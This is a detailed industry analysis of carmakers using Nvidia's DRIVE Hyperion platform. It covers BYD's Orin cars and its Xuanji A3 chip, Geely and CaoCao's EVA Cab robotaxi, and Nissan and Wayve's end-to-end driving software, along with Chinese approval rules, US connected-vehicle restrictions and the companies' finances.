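BYD first adopted Hyperion four years before Nvidia put it on the March 2026 list. In March 2022 the two companies announced that some BYD cars would use the platform for automated driving and parking from the first half of 2023. The cars were to run on Orin, an Nvidia chip that preceded Thor and delivers up to 254 TOPS, according to CnEVPost's *BYD to equip some future models with Nvidia's DRIVE Hyperion platform*. BYD had also formed a joint venture with Momenta three months before the announcement, and Chinese media named Baidu as another supplier of its driving systems.

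The 2022 statement printed in Semiconductor Digest committed BYD only to Hyperion's "computing architecture", so BYD remained free to choose its own sensors. In March 2023, Nvidia (2023) announced that BYD would use Orin in more models from its Dynasty and Ocean series.

### Orin cars and the God's Eye tiers

BYD did sell cars with Orin chips. CarNewsChina's *BYD Seal 07 DM* lists four versions of the 2026 Seal 07, a plug-in hybrid saloon. Three have the smaller Orin N chip, and the fourth, the only one with a lidar, has the faster Orin X. The 2026 Xia minivan follows the same pattern, except that CarNewsChina lists no driving chip for its most basic version. CarNewsChina's *BYD Han DM-i* lists ten versions of the 2025 saloon, of which four have no driving chip, four have Orin N and two have Orin X. These cars show that BYD kept the substance of its promise, but they are too recent to show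 whether it met the 2023 date.

All of them are Level 2 or Level 2+ cars. BYD sells this driver assistance under the name God's Eye and made it standard on most of its models in 2025. Just Auto and ArenaEV described three tiers at the launch:

| Tier | Computer | Lidars | Cars at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| God's Eye A | DiPilot 600 (600 TOPS) | 3 | Yangwang, BYD's luxury brand |
| God's Eye B | DiPilot 300 (300 TOPS) | 1 | Denza and Fang Cheng Bao, and some flagship BYD models |
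| God's Eye C | DiPilot 100 (100 TOPS) | None | Cheaper BYD models |

A God's Eye C car has 12 cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors. That is four fewer radars and three fewer lidars than Hyperion 10 has, so most BYD cars with an Nvidia chip fall well short of Nvidia's Level 4 design. Many other BYD cars have no Nvidia chip. God's Eye mostly uses Nvidia chips in more expensive models and chips from the Chinese firm Horizon Robotics in cheaper ones, according to KrASIA's *BYD's new self-driving chip fails to dispel investors' growth concerns*, a republished Nikkei Asia report.

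In May 2026 BYD began offering the lidar-based God's Eye B on every model for 12,000 yuan (about $1,770), even the Seagull, a small hatchback that starts at 69,800 yuan. Users of the system have reported unintended acceleration, erratic lane changes and steering that nearly sent cars into oncoming traffic, according to The Next Web's *BYD has built China's first 4nm driving chip*.

BYD offered users of the A and B tiers a one-year guarantee. If a car has an accident while its city navigation function is in use, BYD pays for repairs, damage to other people's property and injuries (Mishra, 2026, *BYD debuts 4nm chip for autonomous driving*). The guarantee moves some of the financial risk to BYD but does not raise the automation level, since the driver still has to watch the road.

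### The Level 4 programme of March 2026

Almost nothing is public about BYD's Level 4 programme on Hyperion, and Nvidia named no model, date or city for it in March. Two days after the announcement, Shenzhen Daily, a newspaper in BYD's home city, covered the deal in *BYD, Nvidia team up on L4 autonomous driving* (2026), which quoted only one executive, Jensen Huang. In 2022, by contrast, BYD issued its own press release.

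Nvidia has said little since, and left BYD out of its September survey. The heading on Nvidia's partner page for BYD says Thor "powers next-generation BYD vehicles", but the page is not a reliable guide to current plans because it still says BYD "will" use Hyperion from the first half of 2023.

Huang gave the best clue to what BYD might want from the platform. At a press conference during GTC, he named BYD, Geely, Xpeng and Li Auto as partners and customers that had standardised on Hyperion's sensors and computers. Zhu (2026) quotes him as adding that when such a car goes to Europe, where some countries may not accept the Chinese maker's software, Nvidia's software can take over. In that case, BYD would write the driving software for China and have Nvidia's as a backup for exports. But Huang was describing a general possibility and did not announce a BYD car that would work this way.

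### The Xuanji A3

On 28 May 2026, ten weeks after the Hyperion announcement, BYD's chairman Wang Chuanfu unveiled the Xuanji A3, the company's first computing chip for automated driving. The 4-nanometre chip uses the same class of manufacturing process as Thor and delivers about 700 TOPS. Three of them exceed 2,100 TOPS, which BYD considers enough for Level 3 and Level 4, though this claim, like Nvidia's "level 4-ready", covers only the hardware.

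In the launch coverage, BYD did not state the numerical precision of these figures. Three A3s roughly match the two Thors in Hyperion 10 if the figures are for eight-bit operations, but barely beat one Thor if they are for four-bit operations, which Nvidia uses to rate Thor. KrASIA ranks the three-chip cluster behind Thor X, Nvidia's flagship version. Liu (2026) reported in *Smart-driving chips* that Li Auto, a Chinese rival, rates a single M100 chip of its own at 1,280 TOPS.

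BYD also says the A3 draws 20% less power per unit of computing than comparable chips, and that BYD's own algorithms double the chip's computing efficiency. BYD puts the chip in a laptop-sized central computer that also runs the displays and the electric drive, which separate units used to control. A carmaker that combines these functions in its own computer has less use for a ready-made driving computer from Nvidia.

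Wang said that mass production had begun, but did not say which car would use the chip or when, according to Caixin's *BYD Unveils First In-House Autonomous Driving Chip* (2026). A month later, *BYD's 4nm smart-driving chip signals deeper EV supply-chain integration* (Yu, 2026) reported that BYD planned to install it in a Denza production model in 2027. Yuan Chengyin, the secretary-general of a Chinese alliance for automotive chips, gave the A3 six out of ten because BYD had built it and checked its specifications but not yet proved it in a production car. His assessment appears in 虎嗅网's *比亚迪发布自研4纳米智驾芯片璇玑A3，算力700TOPS* (2026), which reprints an article by the Chinese outlet Jiemian.

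Analysts at Citi estimate that the A3 could cut the total cost of assisted-driving hardware to as little as a third of the cost of a Thor-based system, easing the pressure on models priced between 80,000 and 300,000 yuan. BYD's actual saving per car should be smaller, because many cars in that range now use Horizon chips or Orin N, not Thor. The chief executive of Nio, another Chinese carmaker, has said that its own chip saves about 10,000 yuan a car compared with buying Orin X. BYD sold over 4.6 million electric and hybrid cars in 2025, so it can spread the development cost over many more cars than Nio can.

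BYD also needs the savings. Its net profit fell 55% in the first quarter of 2026, and its sales had already been falling for months.

### Replacing Nvidia or dividing the range

Analysts disagree about what the chip means for Nvidia. AutoTechInsight's *BYD's Xuanji A3 signals a strategic move into high-performance autonomy silicon* predicts that it will gradually replace some of Nvidia's technology in BYD's high-performance systems. Such a change can be quick, as it was at Xpeng, which began using its own Turing chip in July 2025 and had moved nearly all its main models to it by April 2026.

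Citi expects BYD to divide the chips by price, keeping Nvidia's flagship chips in Yangwang and Denza cars and putting the A3 in cheaper ones. Investors also seem to have expected the makers of cheaper chips to lose out, since Horizon's shares fell by nearly 10% at one point on the day after the launch. Jiemian also thought BYD would probably use both bought-in chips and its own for a time, trying its own in some models first.

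An executive at a driving-technology supplier told Jiemian that carmakers often develop chips to make Level 2 and Level 2+ cheaper, and aren't especially trying to reach higher levels. Even a merely usable chip gives them leverage when they negotiate prices with suppliers. If BYD mainly wants to cut costs, it could keep buying Thor for a small Level 4 programme while using the A3 in millions of ordinary cars.

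Citi expects Denza to be one of two brands that stay with Nvidia, yet BYD has reportedly chosen Denza for the first production car with the A3. Both could be true if Denza sells some versions with each chip, as BYD already does with Orin N and Orin X. But starting with a premium brand suggests that BYD also wants to use the A3 at the top of its range.

Huang's idea of switching to Nvidia's software in Europe assumes that BYD's Chinese and European cars share Nvidia's computers. If BYD fits the A3 at home, it would have to build and test separate electronics for export. BYD seems to prefer its own technology for foreign markets anyway. At the June shareholder meeting, Wang said that the company had prepared training centres in Europe, South America, South-East Asia and the Middle East for taking its own Level 3 products abroad, according to 财联社's *王传福：根据现在AI技术的发展 大家可以看到未来L3、L4一定会提前落地* (2026).

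BYD will probably use a mixture of suppliers for the next few years, because it has too many models to change them all at once. After that, Nvidia will have to keep competing with the A3 on price and performance to stay in BYD's cars.

### Trade rules on both sides

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules mainly targeted data centres and had not ended Nvidia's car business in China by March 2026, when Huang still counted BYD as a customer. But carmakers choose chips years before a model goes on sale, and the rules can change in that time. Yuan gave security of supply as one reason for carmakers to design their own chips.

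The controls can also affect chips that Chinese firms design themselves. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department told foreign chip factories to presume that advanced processors ordered by Chinese firms are restricted unless evidence, such as a low transistor count, shows otherwise. Wang said at the launch that BYD was the first carmaker with every capability needed to make chips, from design to fabrication and testing. But BYD's own plants mostly make power and control chips, and an overseas foundry makes the A3, according to an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's article. If so, BYD depends less on Nvidia than before but is still exposed to US policy.

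The Chinese government is also pushing domestic carmakers toward Chinese chips. Nikkei Asia reported in 2025 that the industry ministry wants them to use only chips developed and made in China in some models by 2027. An A3 made in a foreign factory would count as Chinese-developed but not Chinese-made. The target covers only some models, so BYD could still use Nvidia chips in others. The US restricts Chinese connected cars, so BYD has little reason to choose an American chip for the US market.

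### How China approves Level 3 and Level 4

A Chinese carmaker cannot simply switch on Level 3 when its engineers think it is ready. The first approvals took this route:

1. **Road-test permit.** The company may test its own cars on set roads. BYD received China's first Level 3 permit for motorways and expressways in Shenzhen in July 2023.
2. **Pilot programme.** The government selects companies to work towards model approval and limited use on public roads. BYD was in the first group, in 2024.
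3. **Model approval.** The industry ministry approves a particular car for particular conditions. It gave the first Level 3 approvals in December 2025, to cars from Changan and BAIC.
4. **General sale.** This still depends on wider rules, which BYD expected in May could come as soon as 2027.

Even at Level 3, Changan's approved car may drive itself only in congested traffic, in a single lane of a motorway or urban expressway. A Changan subsidiary runs the cars on designated stretches of road. Changan plans to mass-produce Level 3 cars in 2027 and to offer Level 4 in all driving situations in 2028, according to 新浪汽车's *自动驾驶“五年路线图”来了，一批上市公司“竞速”L4* (2026), an article on the web portal Sina.

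In September 2026 nine government bodies issued a plan for the industry up to 2030. They want cars with automated driving in large-scale use by then, with high automation on motorways, urban expressways and some city streets. Guo Shougang of the industry ministry said the ministry would also put mandatory national standards into effect and improve the approval system. Each model will still need its own approval.

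Zheng Yali of the China Society of Automotive Engineers argues that private cars must pass through Level 3 before Level 4, whereas robotaxis, delivery vehicles and machines in mines and ports can go straight to Level 4. 新浪汽车's *新浪自动驾驶热点小时报* (2026), a news digest, carried the remarks, which are the society's view and not a legal rule. Deployment so far supports this view, as WeRide and Pony.ai each have more than 1,800 robotaxis worldwide, while the first private Level 3 cars are still confined to pilots. BAIC uses both routes, since it also supplies the vehicle for one of Pony.ai's robotaxi models and has built nearly a thousand of them.

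### The 120 km/h tests and a Level 4 BYD

On 2 December 2026 BYD announced a permit to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h, two days after putting a batch of Denza N9 SUVs on the road. The higher speed makes Level 3 considerably harder, because the car has to keep driving safely until the person takes over. If that takes ten seconds, a car at 120 km/h covers 333 metres. BYD says its system has ten forms of redundancy across sensing, computing, control, steering and braking.

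The permit puts BYD back at the first of the four steps, with a more ambitious system. Buyers of the N9 cannot use Level 3 on the motorway, as 新浪汽车's *芯片、算法、整车架构全栈自研！比亚迪拿下时速120公里L3自动驾驶测试牌照* (2026) points out.

BYD says it developed the system's chips, algorithms and vehicle architecture itself, according to 凤凰网's *比亚迪拿下时速120公里L3测试牌照，腾势N9已上路实测* (2026). The chip is probably the A3, which would be bad news for Nvidia because Citi expected cars like the N9 to keep using Nvidia's chips. But BYD has used such language loosely before. At the launch of God's Eye, more than a year before the A3 appeared, BYD's senior vice-president Yang Dongsheng also credited the company's own driving chips, while acknowledging computers from Nvidia and Horizon alongside them. The test cars may therefore still contain some Nvidia hardware.

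TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported that Yang said in October that commercial Level 3 could arrive in 2028, with higher automation one or two years later. A Level 4 BYD for private buyers would then come in 2029 or 2030, at least a year after Changan's target. Hyperion moved from Orin to Thor in the four years after BYD first signed up, so Nvidia may well have replaced Thor too by then. If the Denza plan holds, the A3 will have been in production cars for two or three years by that point.

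The March announcement does not rule out an earlier robotaxi, but ArenaEV reported in its coverage of the A3 that BYD will eventually use the chip's architecture in its own robotaxis. The most likely Level 4 BYD vehicles on Hyperion are therefore export models or robotaxis that BYD builds for other companies, and BYD has announced neither.

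## Geely and the EVA Cab robotaxi

Geely, unlike BYD, has shown a robotaxi with Nvidia computers. At the Beijing motor show in late April 2026, less than six weeks after Nvidia's announcement, Geely, the software company Afari and the ride-hailing company CaoCao unveiled a prototype called the EVA Cab. It has electric sliding doors and four seats that face each other. It has no driver's seat or steering wheel, according to Particle.news' *Geely Unveils EVA Cab Robotaxi Prototype at Beijing Auto Show*.

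Robotaxis are usually introduced with a safety driver behind the wheel until the software has been proven, but this cabin doesn't allow that. Geely would have to fit temporary controls or test the software in other cars. The vehicle that goes into service may also differ from the show car, since CaoCao's *China's First Purpose-Built Robotaxi Prototype to Be Unveiled* (2026) promised a "deep customization version" for 2027.

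In October the partners completed the first engineering prototype, which they will use to check that a factory can build the design. They still plan mass production in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *China's First Purpose-Built Robotaxi Engineering Prototype Rolls Off the Line* (2026).

### Nvidia chips and the Hyperion design

Two accounts describe the EVA Cab's hardware differently, and neither matches Hyperion 10. Carsifu's *Auto China 2026* lists three main chips: an Nvidia "SuperChip", an Nvidia Thor U and a Qualcomm Snapdragon 8397. *Geely reveals China's first in-house L4 robotaxi prototype at Auto China 2026* (Ian, 2026) describes hardware from H9, the top tier of the driving system in Geely's private cars.

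| | Hyperion 10 | Geely's H9 tier | EVA Cab, per Carsifu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main chips | Two Thors | Two Thors | "SuperChip", Thor U, Snapdragon 8397 |
| Stated computing speed | Up to 2,000 teraflops per Thor (four-bit) | 1,400 TOPS in total | Over 3,000 TOPS in total |
| Lidars | 3 | 5 | A 2,160-line lidar, number unclear |
| All sensors | 38 | More than 31 | Unclear |

The 3,000 TOPS figure probably overstates the computing power available for driving, because Qualcomm designed the 8397 mainly for dashboards and passenger screens. If the Thor U is as fast as each chip in the H9 tier, it contributes 700 TOPS, which leaves more than 2,300 for the other two components. One full-speed Thor rated at four-bit precision, or two rated at eight-bit precision, would account for most of that, and "SuperChip" could mean either of these or something else.

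The lidar has 2,160 lines, or rows of measurements, as many as the rows in a 4K television picture. Geely says it measures 25.92 million points a second, which would be 1,200 points per row at ten sweeps a second, a common rate for lidars. Its maximum range is 600 metres, which a car travelling at 120 km/h covers in 18 seconds. That is far more range than a taxi needs in city traffic.

ChinaEVHome's *Geely Deepens AI Partnership with Nvidia* (2026) reports that Geely said in March it planned to use Hyperion to develop and commercialise robotaxis. This is the best evidence that the EVA Cab might follow the architecture. Jensen Huang also named Geely and BYD as having standardised on Hyperion. Carmakers may adapt the design, so two extra lidars would not disqualify a car.

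But in September, five months after the show, Nvidia wrote only that Geely "plans" robotaxis on Hyperion and did not mention the EVA Cab. In the same survey, it said only that Zeekr, a Geely brand, had adopted Thor. Nothing published so far establishes that the EVA Cab prototype, which uses Nvidia chips, is a Hyperion car, though the production version may be.

### Who builds, programs and runs it

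Geely engineers and manufactures the car. Afari (Qianli in Chinese) supplies the driving software, Geely Afari Smart Driving (G-ASD). CaoCao helped define what a taxi fleet needs from the vehicle and will run the service.

The three companies are closely linked. Geely created CaoCao in 2015, and Geely's founder, Li Shufu, still controls it. In December 2025 CaoCao signed a partnership with Qianli Intelligent Driving, which CaoCao (2025) described as jointly funded by Geely, Afari and a third company, Mach Intelligent Driving. Most of the work is done within one group of related companies, so the arrangement resembles Waymo's or Baidu's more than Uber's. Geely also sells to outside companies, including WeRide, whose GXR uses a chassis from Geely's Farizon unit.

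CaoCao sometimes presents itself as more of a technology company than its accounts suggest. In an August agreement with the Shanghai taxi operator Dazhong, it took responsibility for the robotaxi technology, including the systems in the car (Monika, 2026, *CaoCao Inc., Dazhong Transportation plan Shanghai Robotaxi partnership*). But it spent only 105 million yuan (about $15 million), or 1% of revenue, on research and development in the first half of 2026. That might pay for fleet software and remote supervision, but hardly for a complete Level 4 driving system, so CaoCao must depend on Geely and Afari for the driving system.

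Nvidia contributes to the software's development and testing, but Afari's program drives the car. Geely said in March that it was working with Nvidia to integrate the Alpamayo models, Cosmos and NuRec into G-ASD to speed up development, simulation and validation.

### The world action model

G-ASD is built around what Geely calls a world action model, or WAM. In driving research, a world model is usually a network that predicts how a scene will change, such as where a cyclist will be in two seconds if the car pulls out now. The system can compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

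Geely uses the term more broadly. *Geely showcases AI ecosystem and unveils EVA Cab Robotaxi* (Megan C, 2026) describes WAM as a central "brain" that coordinates the cockpit, driver assistance, chassis, powertrain and body controls through a "1+2+N" structure. The 1 is presumably WAM, the 2 the cockpit and driving systems, and N the smaller agents for everything else. The description of the parts in The Driven's *Geely unveils purpose-built electric robotaxi as AI race heats up* fits this reading.

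In a private car, the passenger-facing half of the system is Super Eva, an assistant Geely developed with the AI company StepFun. A parent might ask to collect a child from school, stop at a McDonald's on the way and arrive by 5 p.m. Super Eva turns the request into a route with stops, and G-ASD drives the route while the parent supervises. ChinaEVHome also mentions cloud models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which are much too large to run in the car.

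Geely says the EVA Cab's extra computing power let it give WAM seven times as many parameters and process images at three times the rate. In an ordinary network, those two changes together would take about 21 times as much computing. The EVA Cab has only about twice the computing power of the H9 tier, so Geely must be comparing it with a much weaker computer (roughly 140 TOPS), have made the model far more efficient, or be activating only part of the network at a time.

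These descriptions cover what WAM is connected to and how much computing it gets, but not how Geely trained it or how often it makes mistakes. Geely's label for the software, "L4-level assisted driving", is a contradiction in terms. In March, G-ASD became the first Chinese-developed driver-assistance system to gain EU certification, Ian reported. Approval as driver assistance is not evidence that it can drive unsupervised.

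### The cars in Hangzhou and Suzhou

CaoCao had 140 robotaxis at the end of June 2026. They were second-generation vehicles, which predate the EVA Cab and have Geely's redundant controls and sensors fitted at the factory. About 100 were in Hangzhou, where Geely and CaoCao are based. CaoCao also runs a pilot in Suzhou. By April, according to Geely, CaoCao had been operating robotaxis in both cities for more than a year.

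In April, CaoCao became the first ride-hailing company with permission to test cars in Hangzhou without a safety operator inside. It began these tests on 27 July on public roads in the Binjiang district. The cars accept only trips requested at designated stations. Staff at a remote centre watch every journey and can help a car that gets stuck, but they do not drive the cars continuously.

*CaoCao begins Robotaxi testing without onboard safety operator on public roads* (Monika, 2026) describes this as a road test, not a fully open commercial service. It is unclear how many of the 100 cars run without an operator, or whether anyone pays for the rides. CaoCao is removing operators from the fleet in stages, so some cars probably still have one. The cars in Suzhou probably do, since the permit is for Hangzhou.

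CaoCao has taken the driver out of some cars, which most firms on Nvidia's March list have not done. But it used Geely's existing vehicles, so the experience will only partly carry over to the EVA Cab, which has different sensors, computers and seating.

### From 140 cars to 100,000

At the time of the Beijing show, CaoCao said it would put thousands of customised EVA Cabs on the road in 2027 in Abu Dhabi, Hong Kong and five mainland Chinese cities. It planned large-scale deliveries in 2028 and a fleet of 100,000 by 2030, according to Particle.news' *Geely Debuts Eva Cab, a Purpose-Built Robotaxi With L4 Claims*. In June it added a target of 100,000 driverless vans by 2030, according to Gasgoo's *Cao Cao Mobility unveils RoboX AI strategy* (2026).

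To reach 100,000 robotaxis by the end of 2030, the fleet would have to more than quadruple every year. The world had about 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited in the TechNode article *China's robotaxi push puts its business models to a new test* (Lucia, 2026). CaoCao has about 42,000 purpose-built taxis with human drivers.

The agreements CaoCao has signed so far are much more modest:

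| Place | Stated plan | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | Expand driverless testing | About 100 cars, some running without an operator since July |
| Suzhou | Continue the pilot | Pilot under way |
| Shanghai | 100 robotaxis | Agreement with Dazhong in August, with no launch date, area or fleet size |
| Hong Kong | Robotaxi service | Planned joint venture with Octopus, the payment-card company |
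| Abu Dhabi | First robotaxis by the end of 2026 | Memorandum with the investment office; agreement with the local firm K2 in June |
| Ras Al Khaimah | Pilot in designated areas | Memorandum with the transport authority on 25 November |

The Abu Dhabi date will probably slip. In late August, CaoCao's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) said the company was still "prudently assessing" uses and business models there and in Dubai. CaoCao was also more cautious about Hong Kong in its results than in its publicity. The results describe the Octopus venture as a way to advance "ride-hailing services", which could have human drivers. The headline of the next day's press release (CaoCao, 2026) was about robotaxi deployment in Hong Kong and the UAE.

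The 2027 production date has not changed since September, although Ian had put it in the first half of the year and later reports give only the year. The main additions are the engineering prototype and an agreement with Ras Al Khaimah, another of the UAE's emirates. CaoCao would supply passenger and delivery vehicles there and oversee their operation, and K2's transport company, LUMO, would also take part. In *CaoCao Inc. partners with RAKTA to pilot autonomous mobility services*, Monika (2026) also mentions a partnership with the American developer May Mobility on research and possible pilots in Europe. These agreements add locations but no dated order for cars.

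### Who will pay for the fleet

CaoCao has a large business but a weak balance sheet. Its revenue rose 9% to 10.3 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) in the first half of 2026, and its loss shrank from 460 million to 380 million yuan. At the end of June it had 1.6 billion yuan in cash and 7.4 billion in borrowings, and its liabilities exceeded its assets by 4.2 billion.

CaoCao acknowledged conditions that "may cast significant doubt" on its ability to continue as a going concern, meaning its ability to pay its debts for the foreseeable future. Its directors concluded that it could do so for at least the next 12 months, relying partly on a related party's promise of financial support. Geely's parent company already guarantees much of CaoCao's borrowing, and CaoCao also had 5.6 billion yuan in unused bank credit. A sudden collapse is therefore unlikely while Geely supports it, but Geely would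 also have to be willing to pay for the robotaxis.

The price of an EVA Cab is not public. If each cost 200,000 yuan, 100,000 would cost 20 billion yuan, about as much as CaoCao's revenue in 2025. At the end of June, CaoCao had capital commitments of only 55 million yuan, enough for fewer than 300 cars at that price, and it told investors that it had no specific plan for material investments. It had evidently not ordered thousands of cars by that date, though it could still do so for 2027.

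CaoCao could avoid buying most of the cars. Lucia reports that WeRide sells vehicles and licenses its technology, while overseas partners pay for the fleets and operate them. Xpeng plans a similar arrangement. The Emirati partners might also pay for and operate CaoCao's fleet, but CaoCao would then keep a smaller share of the fares.

More experienced companies have not yet shown that robotaxis are profitable. WeRide says its Guangzhou service covers its costs per vehicle, but the group lost 310 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026. Pony.ai earned $17.8 million from robotaxi services in the same quarter and lost $136.3 million overall. CaoCao's advantages include 44.6 million monthly users, an existing system for dispatching and maintaining cars, and human drivers it can send when a robotaxi is unavailable. But its savings on finding customers will not help much if the cars need too many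 remote staff or spend too long parked.

### The US rule on connected cars

The United States is not among CaoCao's target markets, and American law would keep the EVA Cab out anyway. On 14 January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on cars linked to China or Russia. BIS was concerned that companies from those countries could be forced to hand over data or allow remote access to vehicles. The rule covers vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so heavy lorries and full-size buses are exempt.

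It restricts connectivity systems, such as cellular modules and their software, and automated-driving software, which means Level 3 and above. The bans arrive in stages:

- **Model year 2027:** carmakers may not sell cars with connectivity or automated-driving software from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. Carmakers with such ties may not sell new connected cars containing the restricted technology at all, BIS states, even if they build them in the United States. Model-year 2027 cars generally began to reach dealers in 2026.
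- **Model year 2030:** the ban extends to connectivity hardware. For parts without a model year, it starts on 1 January 2029.

BIS also requires importers and manufacturers to declare every year that they comply. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026), dates the software requirements to 17 March 2026, the day after Nvidia's announcement.

Companies can ask for exceptions. A general authorisation covers a whole class of activity, and BIS has issued three since the final rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import ban on connected vehicles narrowed with general authorizations*. A specific authorisation covers one applicant. Volvo Cars, which Geely's parent company majority-owns, obtained permission to keep selling in the United States, according to Dealership Guy's *Volvo cleared to continue U.S. vehicle imports despite China connected car restrictions*.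 Automotive Logistics' *US Department of Commerce denies Polestar authorisation under Connected Vehicle Rule* reports that Polestar, another brand in the Geely group, was denied permission, will lose the right to sell cars there from model year 2027 and plans to concentrate on Europe. Chinese ownership therefore does not automatically bar a carmaker from the US market, but a Geely brand needs the Commerce Department's consent.

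The EVA Cab has two problems under the rule because both Afari's software and the car's manufacturer are Chinese. Replacing G-ASD with Nvidia's driving software would solve only the software problem. The same applies to BYD, so Huang's idea of switching to Nvidia's software abroad would not open the American market.

Congress may soon make the restrictions stricter and harder to reverse. On 2 December 2026, members of both parties announced an agreement on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would ban the sale, manufacture and import of Chinese vehicles for at least 15 years. Stumpf reported in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that the House would vote the following week and that the bill needed a two-thirds majority. The House Select Committee on the CCP described the deal as an agreement between both chambers in *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan,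 Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). Senate support matters because Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, warned in July that the bill needed substantial changes (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*).

*US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) reported in July that the bill also contains limits on Chinese ownership that could affect carmakers based outside China. Volvo is an obvious candidate. Its current authorisation comes from the Commerce Department, and Congress could override it unless the final law protects such decisions.

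## Nissan and Wayve

Nissan's Hyperion vehicle is a prototype robotaxi based on the electric LEAF, with driving software from Wayve, a London company founded in 2017. The two companies took it to GTC in March 2026. Earlier that month they had signed a memorandum of understanding with Uber to offer rides in Tokyo. Nissan also plans to use Wayve's software for driver assistance in cars for private buyers.

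### Who supplies what

Nissan engineers the vehicle and Wayve supplies the AI Driver, the software that drives it. Nvidia provides two Thor chips, DriveOS and the Halos safety technology. Uber offers the rides in its app. Because Nissan's cars use Wayve's software, they do not count towards the 28-city fleet that Uber plans with Nvidia.

In Japan, only licensed taxi companies may operate passenger services, and in August Uber chose a fifth company, Hinomaru Kotsu, to run the cars. According to Just Auto, Hinomaru Kotsu will handle charging, cleaning, inspections and maintenance, and its drivers will sit behind the wheel as safety operators.

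Several of the partners own part of Wayve, so they have a financial interest in the software they praise. Nissan, Nvidia and Uber all invested in the $1.2 billion funding round that Wayve announced in February. Uber also promised more money for robotaxis if Wayve reaches agreed milestones. This could come to about $300 million, the difference between the round and the $1.5 billion total.

Nvidia also earns money when Wayve trains its models. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Agrees to Supply Cloud Computing for Wayve's AI Driver* (2026) reports that Wayve will use Nvidia's Blackwell processors through the cloud company CoreWeave, under an agreement announced on 9 November. So Nvidia can profit from the Nissan project even though Wayve competes with Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack.

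The LEAF has cameras covering all directions, radar around the body and one forward-facing lidar, according to Wayve (2026). It therefore has to rely on cameras and radar to the sides and rear. Hyperion 10 now has three lidars, so the prototype may follow the version described at the platform's launch. Wayve adds that the vehicle can carry more long-range sensors for collecting data and checking the system, which need not be part of the final robotaxi.

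Nissan still has work to do on the vehicle. In March, Wayve described the company as "developing" a car with fully redundant systems. The Tokyo pilot can start before that car is finished because a person can take over if the steering or brakes fail.

### How the AI Driver works

In a conventional self-driving system, one program identifies objects, another predicts their movements and a third plans a path. Engineers decide what information passes between them. For example, if the first program outputs a cyclist only as a moving box, the third can't take into account that the cyclist has just looked over one shoulder.

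Wayve uses end-to-end learning, in which a single neural network learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions. In the basic form of this training, the network receives a recording of a human drive and proposes an action. The training program compares this action with what the driver did and adjusts the whole network to reduce the difference. The parts that process images therefore learn to pick out whatever helps with driving, including cues that no engineer listed.

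Recordings of good drivers contain few examples of how to recover from mistakes such as drifting towards the kerb, because good drivers rarely make them. If a network is trained only to copy these drivers, a small error can take the car into a situation that is rare in the training data, where the network makes a larger error. Developers therefore add other training, such as practice in simulation. Wayve's GAIA model generates driving videos from text and can produce scenes that are rare on real roads.

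The AI Driver also doesn't use high-definition maps, which record lanes, kerbs and traffic lights to within a few centimetres. A company that uses such maps has to survey every street before its cars can drive there, and again after roadworks. Wayve's software works out the layout from its sensors as it drives. This makes it much cheaper to enter a new city, but the car has no stored record of a junction to use when a lorry hides the traffic light.

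The software also has to handle a different camera view in each type of vehicle. Wayve has fitted the AI Driver to at least three models: the Nissan LEAF, the Nissan Ariya and the Ford Mustang Mach-E. This is good evidence that the software can be moved between cars, but not that it drives equally well in all of them.

### Test results

Wayve described its tests more fully in its early research papers than it does in its recent publicity. In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (2020), Hawke, Shen, Gurau and colleagues trained a network on about 30 hours of human driving, collected over six months. They tested it in a real car on 35 kilometres of European city streets, using routes that were not in the training data. The network controlled both steering and speed, but the traffic was simple, and 35 kilometres is far too short to measure how often a car would crash.

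In *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (2022), Hu, Corrado, Griffiths and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to test a network trained on recorded drives in a town and weather it had not encountered in training. Its driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, was 31% higher than the best earlier method's. This is a clean test of transfer to new conditions, but simulated pedestrians and drivers are more predictable than real ones, and the commercial AI Driver is a different and much larger system.

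Wayve's main claim today is that it has driven "zero-shot" in more than 500 cities, meaning without first training on data from each one. News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026) puts these test drives in 70 countries. The range is impressive and supports the argument against detailed maps. But the number of cities does not show how far the car drove in each or how often the safety driver had to step in, so it cannot be compared with another company's safety record.

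On 3 September 2026, Wayve and Uber began carrying passengers in Mach-Es anywhere in London except to and from airports (Wayve, 2026). This is an unusually large area, since robotaxi services often begin in a few districts. Passengers pay no extra and can switch to an ordinary car before the Wayve car arrives.

But every car has a licensed operator behind the wheel, and Wayve has said only that driverless rides will come "in the future", according to *Uber and Wayve set to launch first UK robotaxis in summer*. Having an operator makes it much easier to offer a large service area, because the operator can correct the software's mistakes on unfamiliar streets before anyone is hurt.

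### Why the software is hard to verify

The long-standing objection to end-to-end driving is that engineers can't test its parts separately. In a conventional system, they can test whether the perception program detects pedestrians and whether the planner stops for them, but in a single network they mostly see the final behaviour. Retraining the network to handle roundabouts better may also change how the car behaves at zebra crossings.

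Road tests alone cannot settle whether a driving system is safe enough. If a system has fatal crashes at a rate of *p* per kilometre, its chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is roughly *e*^(−*pn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a company needs this chance to be 5% or less, which means driving about 3/*p* kilometres without a fatal crash. A target of one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres would therefore require 300 million kilometres. A hundred cars driving 300 kilometres a day would need 27 years to cover that distance, and a major software update would weaken the evidence from earlier driving.

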